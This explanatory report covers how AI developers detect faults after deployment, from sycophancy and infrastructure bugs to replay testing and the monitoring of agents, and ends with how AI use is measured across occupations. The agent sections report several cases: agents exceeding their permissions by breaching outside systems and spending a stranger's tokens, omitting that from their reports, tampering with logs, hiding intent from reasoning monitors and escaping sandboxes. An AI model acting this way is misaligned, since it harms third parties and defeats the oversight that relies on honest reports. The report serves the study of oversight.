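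Suppose 20 of every 1,000 conversations involve someone about to make a bad decision. The old version objects in all 20 and receives five thumbs-up in total, while the new version applauds in all 20 and receives 15. If nothing else changes, the test will record ten more thumbs-up per 1,000 conversations, and the company will count the update as an improvement.

Measuring how often people return wouldn't solve this, because an A/B test would count a return to a sycophantic chatbot as a success. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who received sycophantic answers were less inclined to apologise but more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

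Ratings are more useful for detecting faults that users can see for themselves. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less reliable because people also give it to replies that mislead them, as Anthropic found with conversations that could distort a user's judgment.

Only the hands-on testing turned up any warning signs. But OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting the metrics ahead of the testers' concerns. That criticism is fair for this launch, but it is less clear what rule OpenAI should have followed. Testers may feel slightly uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI has not said how often their doubts prove right.

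### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (inventing false information) as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is an indirect measure or a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and improve its A/B tests. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

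In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Later evidence is mixed. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 kinds of bad behaviour that OpenAI tracks. The list includes emotional reliance, which was not part of the release process in April 2025. It has no category for sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for it separately.

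The goblins are a small example of staff impressions affecting a product. When employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they immediately noticed its frequent mentions of goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. This was an easy decision because the instruction took little effort and didn't delay a launch. A better test of the promise would be whether OpenAI withheld an update that users loved because its testers felt uneasy.

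### Software faults at Anthropic

Between August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse, although nobody had retrained the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to the software and servers that run Claude.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | 4 September, with the fix reaching every platform by 18 September | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts |
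| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| Faulty word selection | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word |

A repair exposed the third fault. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and chooses among the most likely. Anthropic's software found these words with a quick approximation that sometimes gave completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the error, but engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

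Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, and most users saw nothing wrong. GPT-4o's flattery was easier to recognise because the update reached everyone within two days and produced replies that people wanted to share.

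An evaluation would have needed a very large sample to detect a fault of that size. If Claude normally completes 80% of tasks and misrouted requests succeed 60% of the time, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall rate from 80% to 79.84%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, Anthropic would need to score about a million answers before the change and another million after it. At the worst hour, on 31 August, misrouting affected 16% of requests. Under the same assumptions, the overall rate would fall to 76.8%, and about 2,500 answers on each side would be enough to detect the drop.

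Anthropic's evaluations were also too noisy, and they missed the damage because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company tried changes on small "canary" groups first, but it did not continuously run quality evaluations on the live service. On 29 August, a routine change in how it shared requests among servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change.

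Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. Anthropic has kept the limits and says it will build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening those limits.

The apparent scale of the problem also depended on whether one counted requests or users. On 9 September, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted the company's statement that the first fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. According to the later report, about 30% of the people using Claude Code in the period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

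Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the live service. Six months later, three changes to Claude Code caused another decline in quality. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, emphasises that the fault lay in the software around the models. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced how much the agent reasoned by default, after internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained. A bug introduced on 26 March and fixed on 10 April made the agent forgetful by repeatedly deleting its earlier reasoning. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write less, which made the agent's code worse, and removed it four days later.

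Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds of the program from the public, that the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality, and that the deletion bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. Anthropic's September promises, which were mainly about servers, evidently hadn't covered these gaps.

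### Gradual release and alerts

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to 1% of users, then 10%, before releasing it more widely. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If it had kept the April update at 1% of users until Sunday, roughly a hundredth as many people would have received the flattery. But gradual release helps detect a problem only if somebody measures the right thing, since the A/B test was itself a small release and its result was favourable.

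Some faults also don't appear in a small or short trial. The share of misrouted Claude requests jumped when Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic across the whole service. The deletion bug appeared only after a session had been idle, so a tester who worked without a break would have missed it. Anthropic has since promised "soak periods", in which a limited group uses a change for some time before its wider release, and says that more of its staff will use the same builds as the public.

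Automatic alerts can detect changes in a model's text. After the corrupted answers, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. Thai characters are easy to detect because they rarely belong in an English answer. A rise in the use of "goblin" is harder to catch unless somebody already suspects it. If a company tracked 50,000 words each week and raised an alert whenever a change in a word's frequency had less than a 1 in 1,000 probability of arising by chance, it would still receive about 50 false alerts a week.

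An agent's actions can be more informative than its words. During the Claude Code decline, Stella Laurenzo, who works outside Anthropic, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the agent's requests to read files, edit them or run commands. InfoQ reports that she found Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she reported, but users who keep their own logs can look for a decline without the company's help, as she did.

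OpenAI has also tried to find unknown faults through users' reactions. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether ChatGPT was responsible. In one conversation, the user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT, without asking what the user meant, wrote one that deleted entire rows. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

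Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, but if 1% of other conversations broke the rules, about 98% of those with worsening mood would still have followed them. The method detected known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone. It would probably be much worse at detecting sycophancy, since people who enjoy flattery have no reason to sound upset.

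A company needs to know how much the rate of any behaviour it tracks normally varies. OpenAI's researchers compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour over time and found that, for a typical kind, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but a company whose alerts didn't allow for it would often mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of a new model.

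### Replaying past conversations

An A/B test gives two versions of a model to different people, who ask different questions. A company can instead replay the same past prompts through both versions, so any differences in the answers aren't caused by different questions.

OpenAI first published its replay method in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later tested it on about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They compared it with OpenAI's existing pre-release method, which uses difficult prompts from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, a rate covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

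The replay did less well when compared with the simple assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, it came closer to the true rate than that assumption did for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer in eight of 11 cases. These larger changes matter most, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

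The replay's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", a behaviour first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own recent conversations again. The rates should have matched those of the live service, so any difference had to come from the test system. They concluded that differences between the test system and the live service caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

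OpenAI also could not have had exactly these forecasts for GPT-5.4 at launch. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then improved the test system and registered new ones on 20 April. They did not look at the results until the following day, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to them. After they later corrected two errors that had favoured the replay, it did better than the difficult prompts on six of nine kinds of misbehaviour, down from eight.

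Besides counting known problems, an automated audit searches the replayed conversations for new ones. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers established this after the release, when they already knew about the behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they audited live conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They designed that audit to detect any problem occurring in more than about three replies per 100,000, assuming it would catch every problem that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

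A replay might have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, which was common enough for users to notice within days. OpenAI would still have needed a grader that penalised excessive agreement, and the April evaluations had none. Replay also replaces only one reply at a time, so it could miss flattery that builds up over a conversation.

Outsiders can run a version of this test on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that the WildChat errors were about 37 times as large for behaviour connected with agents, such as lying about the use of tools, as for other behaviour. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and are mostly short chats.

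Replaying an agent's work is difficult even for its developer, because the agent may need files that have since changed, and an untested model with access to live systems could do real damage. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. A third model had to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator was basic, and 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only services. OpenAI reported that in these simulations GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

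## Unauthorised actions by AI agents

Bad advice from a chatbot does harm only if someone follows it, and that person can complain to the company. An agent can do harm directly, and the victim may be someone who has never used the product. If an agent damages that person's server, they have no reply to rate, and they may not know which company's agent did it or that an agent was involved.

The agent's user may not know about an unauthorised action either. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model had to update a cryptocurrency application and launch it on a test network. It needed test tokens, which have no real value, and could not get enough from free services. Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, a Vietnamese account of the case, describes how the model then spent tokens from a stranger's wallet. The model's final report left this out, as Ofonagoro (2026) notes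 in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, so anyone who judged the work by that report would have called it a success.

Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look acceptable. An office agent may have permission to open a customer list, attach files to messages and write to people outside the firm, but if it does all three in a row, it may leak the list. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which a model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that had blocked it. OpenAI concluded that a monitor must consider what the whole sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether the rules allow each one.

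### What a monitoring model reads

To monitor an agent, a company records its tool calls, each tool's output and the agent's messages to the user. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and the developer can record that too. A second language model, the monitor, then reads the record. OpenAI's monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass security.

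In the wallet case, the final report revealed nothing. The tool calls would have shown a payment, but a monitor would also have had to work out that the wallet belonged to somebody else. The written reasoning was much more revealing, because in it the agent asked whether using the tokens was ethical and concluded that it was acceptable because the wallet seemed abandoned and the tokens were worthless.

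Written reasoning helps a monitor only if it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed that a monitor could catch models subverting tests and deceiving users by reading their reasoning. But when OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts" in that reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. Training a model to satisfy the monitor may therefore remove signs of misbehaviour from its reasoning without stopping the misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that written reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release in September 2026.

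Tool calls are harder to disguise, but agents may interfere with the logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their attempts to trick the program that scored their work. Companies therefore need to keep their monitoring records where agents can't change them.

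### From a flag to a decision

A flag has no effect until a person or a program acts on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the procedure the company introduced after the attack. The monitors alert researchers and security engineers, and for the most severe alerts, the people on call must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's technical report on the attack also sets a goal of sending the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could continue for an hour after its activity is detected.

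An agent can take many actions in that time. Dubach, a blogger who summarised Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, puts the agent's total at 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July 2026, or roughly 150 to 190 an hour.

For its long-running models, OpenAI uses a monitor that can itself pause the session and ask the user to review it. This is faster, but the user wants the task finished and can dismiss the warning as a false alarm. Users may not review carefully, given that most testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code approved a plainly dangerous command.

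False alarms limit how much people can review. OpenAI later searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 100,000, it would raise 10,000 false alarms per billion runs. At ten minutes each, one person would need most of a working year to review them.

Reviewers looking for the runs most likely to go wrong can start with long runs on tasks that no model has solved. The Hugging Face attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. The agents involved had also done unusually large amounts of reasoning.

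Reviewers also need to separate serious cases from minor ones when they calculate rates. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack, looking for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during the run, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

### How much OpenAI monitored

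Before the attack, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning in many of its largest training runs and in "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents. It didn't report the exact percentage, the share of sessions flagged, or the number of false alarms. The monitors did not run on the ExploitGym tests.

This gap matters more than the average. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' work and its monitor catches 95% of the serious cases it sees. It will catch about 86% of all serious cases if they are spread evenly, but none if they all occur in the unmonitored 10%. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the cybersecurity tests to measure the models' full abilities, so these runs were riskier than most as well as unmonitored.

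OpenAI has since made this monitoring compulsory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For models of Astra's class, the rule also covers all other tool use. This should close the gap if OpenAI applies the rule everywhere.

Monitoring had worked better during an earlier trial, in which OpenAI let a limited number of its staff use a long-running model. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it left its restricted environment and also posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already copied the idea, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cited it. The leak was harmless, but it shows why stopping an agent may not undo what it has done.

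OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further and built the monitor that reviews whole sessions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. But one missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It failed only because it timed out, so the low rating seems to partly reflect luck.

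OpenAI restored access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. That is encouraging, though OpenAI might not have known about any evasion that the monitor missed. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who noticed, and when

Detection lag is the time between an event and its discovery by the party responsible for the system. The table compares four incidents from 2026. All four happened during tests or internal research, and none involved a product in public use.

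| Incident | Setting | Event | Developer found out | Victim notified | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | Internal test | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | Internal test | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| An OpenAI model spent tokens from a stranger's wallet | Internal research | 26 June | 25 September | — | By 19 October |
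| Claude entered the systems of three organisations | Safety tests | From April | By 30 July | — | 30 July |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

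On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems that had played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found traces that matched Hugging Face's evidence, and it made the connection the next day. The alert would not have sounded if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone. Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack eventually, because it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

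The seven-day lag from the end of the attack understates the problem, because OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down the affected service and repaired it, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling that alert did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

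OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, and a monitor tuned on a known case will naturally do well on it. An earlier alert would have prevented the attack only if the responders had stopped the run, which they had declined to do in June.

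The wallet case is better evidence that the monitors can find something new. OpenAI discovered the case after a lag of 91 days, when it extended its monitoring to old records. Without the monitoring and the stored logs, the company might never have found out.

OpenAI also found the Medicare incident by searching old records, in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal publishes statistics about it. During an internal test, an agent researching public spending on medicine was refused some information and gained unauthorised access to the portal. It read internal file names and aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

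TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the breach, but it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was just under 83 days. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and about another month to report it. It told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*) that it had spent that month "validating and investigating the facts", so even instant detection would not have removed this part of the delay.

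The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the portal's owners had not detected the intrusion themselves, and that the prime minister promised to investigate why. Hugging Face's security team could recognise an attack within days, but a developer can't count on every victim to do the same.

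Braddish reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing* that a mistake gave Anthropic's Claude access to the internet during cybersecurity tests. At least three months passed between the earliest breach, in April, and Anthropic's announcement. People who believe a test is sealed off have little reason to look for damage outside it, so developers need to monitor the boundary of the test as well as the model, for example by checking for any contact with outside systems.

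### Quick detection and slow response

OpenAI seems to have become faster at detection after the summer, but it may still respond slowly. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, describes an agent that escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, and if OpenAI treated the alert as one of the most severe, the company missed the 30-minute target it had announced less than a month earlier.

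The lawsuit also suggests that the public record of incidents is far from complete. California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents. Not all of these were successful attacks, and the total depends on what counts as losing control. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

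Some incidents became public only because outsiders found them. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed, according to MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI published six more incidents, the first it disclosed under a new framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). In October it added four more, including two that it rated "critical" but had taken months to discover and disclose, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

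The Medicare and wallet incidents both happened in June, and OpenAI found them later because it had started to look. The number of announcements in the autumn therefore doesn't show that agents suddenly became much more dangerous then. To tell whether the problem is growing, OpenAI would have to run the same monitor on every month's records.

### What the incidents imply for public products

These cases can't show how often agents take unauthorised actions in public use. OpenAI's customers get agents with extra instructions, filters and a second model that reviews risky actions, but the tests lacked most of these safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its standard product software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym tasks.

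That is a large improvement, and customers seldom ask for anything like an ExploitGym task, so the rate in public use should be lower still. It is unlikely to be zero, since Anthropic's review of flagged Claude Code sessions found seriously harmful actions that users had not explicitly requested. Even a low rate would produce many failures across millions of sessions. A developer would have to review a random sample of ordinary sessions as well as the flagged ones to estimate the rate, and publish how many of each it reviewed.

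## Measuring how AI is used across occupations

To find out whether AI is changing employment, researchers need to know which work people use it for. Company logs contain millions of requests but seldom include the user's job, so researchers compare each request with a standard list of work tasks.

Analysts usually match AI conversations to occupations using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks of around 800 occupations. It also groups similar tasks into 2,040 detailed work activities, then into 332 intermediate ones, and so on up to nine very broad ones. A language model matches each conversation to the closest entry at one of these levels. Analysts then assign the conversation to the occupations that O*NET links to that entry.

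*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the large AI companies match AI use to work activities in different ways. Anthropic assigns a whole conversation to one task, while OpenAI assigns a single message to one of the 332 intermediate activities. Microsoft assigns a whole conversation with its Copilot assistant and splits the weight equally if several activities fit.

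### What the match leaves out

O*NET describes many tasks by their purpose, which a conversation may not reveal. For example, it lists "Research topics in area of expertise" for economics professors. If an economics professor asks a chatbot to help analyse data for a paper, the model classifying the conversation may match it to an entry about analysing data for trends, which O*NET doesn't list for her occupation. The analysts will then count her request under other occupations.

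Bick and colleagues found that 15.1% of ChatGPT use was classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of US workers work in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. Many more people edit, but O*NET usually includes editing in a larger task, such as preparing a report.

OpenAI has studied users whose occupations it knew. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, classified over 800,000 work messages from Americans in eight groups of occupations, including sales, law and engineering. They found that 61.5% of the messages concerned generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8% concerned tasks from the user's own occupation and 16.8% concerned tasks from another. If they had inferred users' occupations from the tasks, they would have been wrong about 43.5% of the messages that pointed to a particular occupation.

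Chin and Richmond suggest that AI helps people do work they used to pass to a specialist. For example, a salesperson might explore customer data without an analyst. That may be happening, but the users' messages can't show what the same people did before they had ChatGPT. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in every group outside finance, but salespeople already did calculations before chatbots existed.

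A count of conversations also says little about how many workers use AI for a task. In Bick and colleagues' framework, the count has three parts:

conversations about a task = amount of the task people do × share of it done with AI × conversations needed each time

Suppose 10,000 programmers each fix a bug and 1,000 lawyers each review a contract. If 30% of the programmers use AI and need five conversations each, they produce 15,000 conversations. If 60% of the lawyers use it and need one each, they produce 600. The logs will contain 25 times as many conversations about bugs as about contracts, even though the lawyers are twice as likely to use AI.

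### Theoretical exposure

Researchers can also ask what AI could do, without looking at any conversations. Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up, as judged from task descriptions. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 in *GPTs are GPTs*. According to Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory, who work at Anthropic, average these scores over an occupation's tasks and weight them by working time:

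theoretical exposure = share of time on tasks that score 1 + 0.5 × share of time on tasks that score 0.5

A score of 100% means that AI could halve the time needed for every task in an occupation, which is still far from doing the job unaided. The ratings also assume an early 2023 language model that accepts at most 2,000 words of input and has no access to recent facts, so they may now be too low for some tasks.

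For other tasks, exposure scores overstate how much people will actually use AI. Authorising drug refills scores 1, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never observed Claude doing it. Legal limits, software requirements or the need for a person to check the result can delay the use of AI. Bick and colleagues compared several exposure scores with workers' own reports of AI use and found that the scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores predicted, while chief executives and construction equipment operators used it more.

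### Six editions of the Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index in 2025, using Clio to match Claude conversations with O*NET tasks. The third edition, from September 2025, added a geographic analysis and data on business use through the API, which lets a company's software send requests to Claude.

The Index divides use into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user gives Claude a task and contributes little else. Automation includes single instructions, such as a request to translate a document, and "feedback loops", such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version. In augmentation, the user learns something, works on a task with Claude, or asks for comments on their own work. The two can be hard to distinguish, since a person who asks for three versions of an email might be correcting Claude's work or developing their own.

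In data from November 2025, augmentation made up just over half of conversations in the Claude chat product, while automation dominated API use. The difference is partly because people use the API for bulk tasks that involve no back-and-forth, such as processing 10,000 invoices.

The January 2026 edition added five measures, which Anthropic (2026) calls "primitives":

- the skills of the user and of the AI
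- the complexity of the task
- how much autonomy the user gives Claude
- whether Claude succeeds
- whether the purpose is work, education or personal

Claude produces all five by answering questions about anonymised transcripts.

The fifth edition used data from February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of chat use, down from 24% three months earlier. Over the same period, programming was moving from chat to the API, where Claude Code accounted for a growing share of use. This shift may partly explain why chat use became more varied. In the API, the ten most common tasks reached 33% of use.

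The sixth edition, published in June 2026, shows how much the figures depend on which product people use. Anthropic found that the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. On a five-point scale, Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work, and most of the difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. If a company's staff switch from chat to Claude Code, their work will look more automated even if they produce the same articles.

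Anthropic's index page still gave 26 June 2026 as its last update in mid-November, so the June edition appears to be the latest.

### Asking users about their work

The June edition also contained the first results of a survey. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of up to 20 sessions each, leaving out anyone with fewer than five sessions. The survey asked what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own now and in a year. Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for a year ahead than for now, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

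People in occupations where Claude already did more of the tasks gave higher estimates of what AI could do today, but they did not expect faster progress over the next year than other people did. Respondents' estimates were also higher than the share of tasks Anthropic had observed in Claude use, and Anthropic concluded that people "use AI for more than we give it credit for". The answers can't support this conclusion, because the question asked what AI could do, and someone who believes AI could write all her reports may still write them herself.

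Survey respondents who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their future pay and their chances of finding another job. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be because enthusiasts delegate more. The survey could also have missed people harmed by automation, since anyone who lost a job and stopped using Claude would not have had enough recent sessions to qualify. Women made up only 12% of the linked sample.

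Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of Claude sessions matched management tasks. This is the most useful result for judging the task match. Anthropic explains the gap by saying that managers use Claude for other things. For example, a manager who asks for help with a spreadsheet looks like an analyst in the logs.

### Why the companies' figures disagree

Bick and colleagues compared the companies' data with their own survey of US workers, conducted in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important O*NET activities, and asked which of these they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. The table shows the most common of the 332 intermediate activities in each source.

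| Source | Most common activity | Its share of AI use | Share of the ten most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Editing written materials or documents | 15.1% | 53.0% |
| Claude | Designing computer systems or applications | 16.7% | 46.0% |
| Microsoft Copilot | Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 23.2% | 60.8% |
| Survey of workers | Directing an organisation's operations or procedures | 4.1% | 22.2% |

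The activity shares agree poorly across the three products. The correlation is 0.38 between ChatGPT and Claude, 0.26 between ChatGPT and Copilot, and 0.08 between Claude and Copilot, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A few very common activities account for most of this disagreement. When activities are compared only by their rank, from most to least common, the correlations rise to 0.62–0.69.

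Some of the disagreement is about fine distinctions between activities. When Bick and colleagues merged the activities into nine broad groups, the correlation between ChatGPT and Claude rose to 0.94. Copilot remained different from both, perhaps because people use it for different work or because Microsoft can assign one conversation to several activities. The Claude data also come from an earlier release (March 2025) than the ChatGPT data (February 2026).

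Each company also leaves out some of its customers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, includes only accounts that individuals generally manage. It excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

The survey is better at showing which occupations use AI because it starts from the worker's job, but it isn't a perfect standard for the other sources. People could choose only from the ten activities they saw, which seldom included editing, so editing made up 0.1% of the AI use they reported. The real share is probably between that and ChatGPT's 15.1%.

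### How observed exposure works

Massenkoff and McCrory created a measure called observed exposure to show how far an occupation's tasks appear in actual AI use. They count a task as covered if a language model could theoretically speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, based on data from August and November 2025. A covered task counts fully if the use is fully automated and half if it is augmentative. They then average over all the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

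The table applies this to an invented occupation, an insurance clerk with four tasks.

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical score | Use of Claude | Adds to theoretical exposure | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter claims in a database | 30% | 1 | Common, automated | 30% | 30% |
| Write to customers | 20% | 1 | Common, augmentative | 20% | 10% |
| Compare claims with scanned records | 30% | 0.5 | Too rare to count | 15% | 0% |
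| Inspect damaged property | 20% | 0 | None | 0% | 0% |
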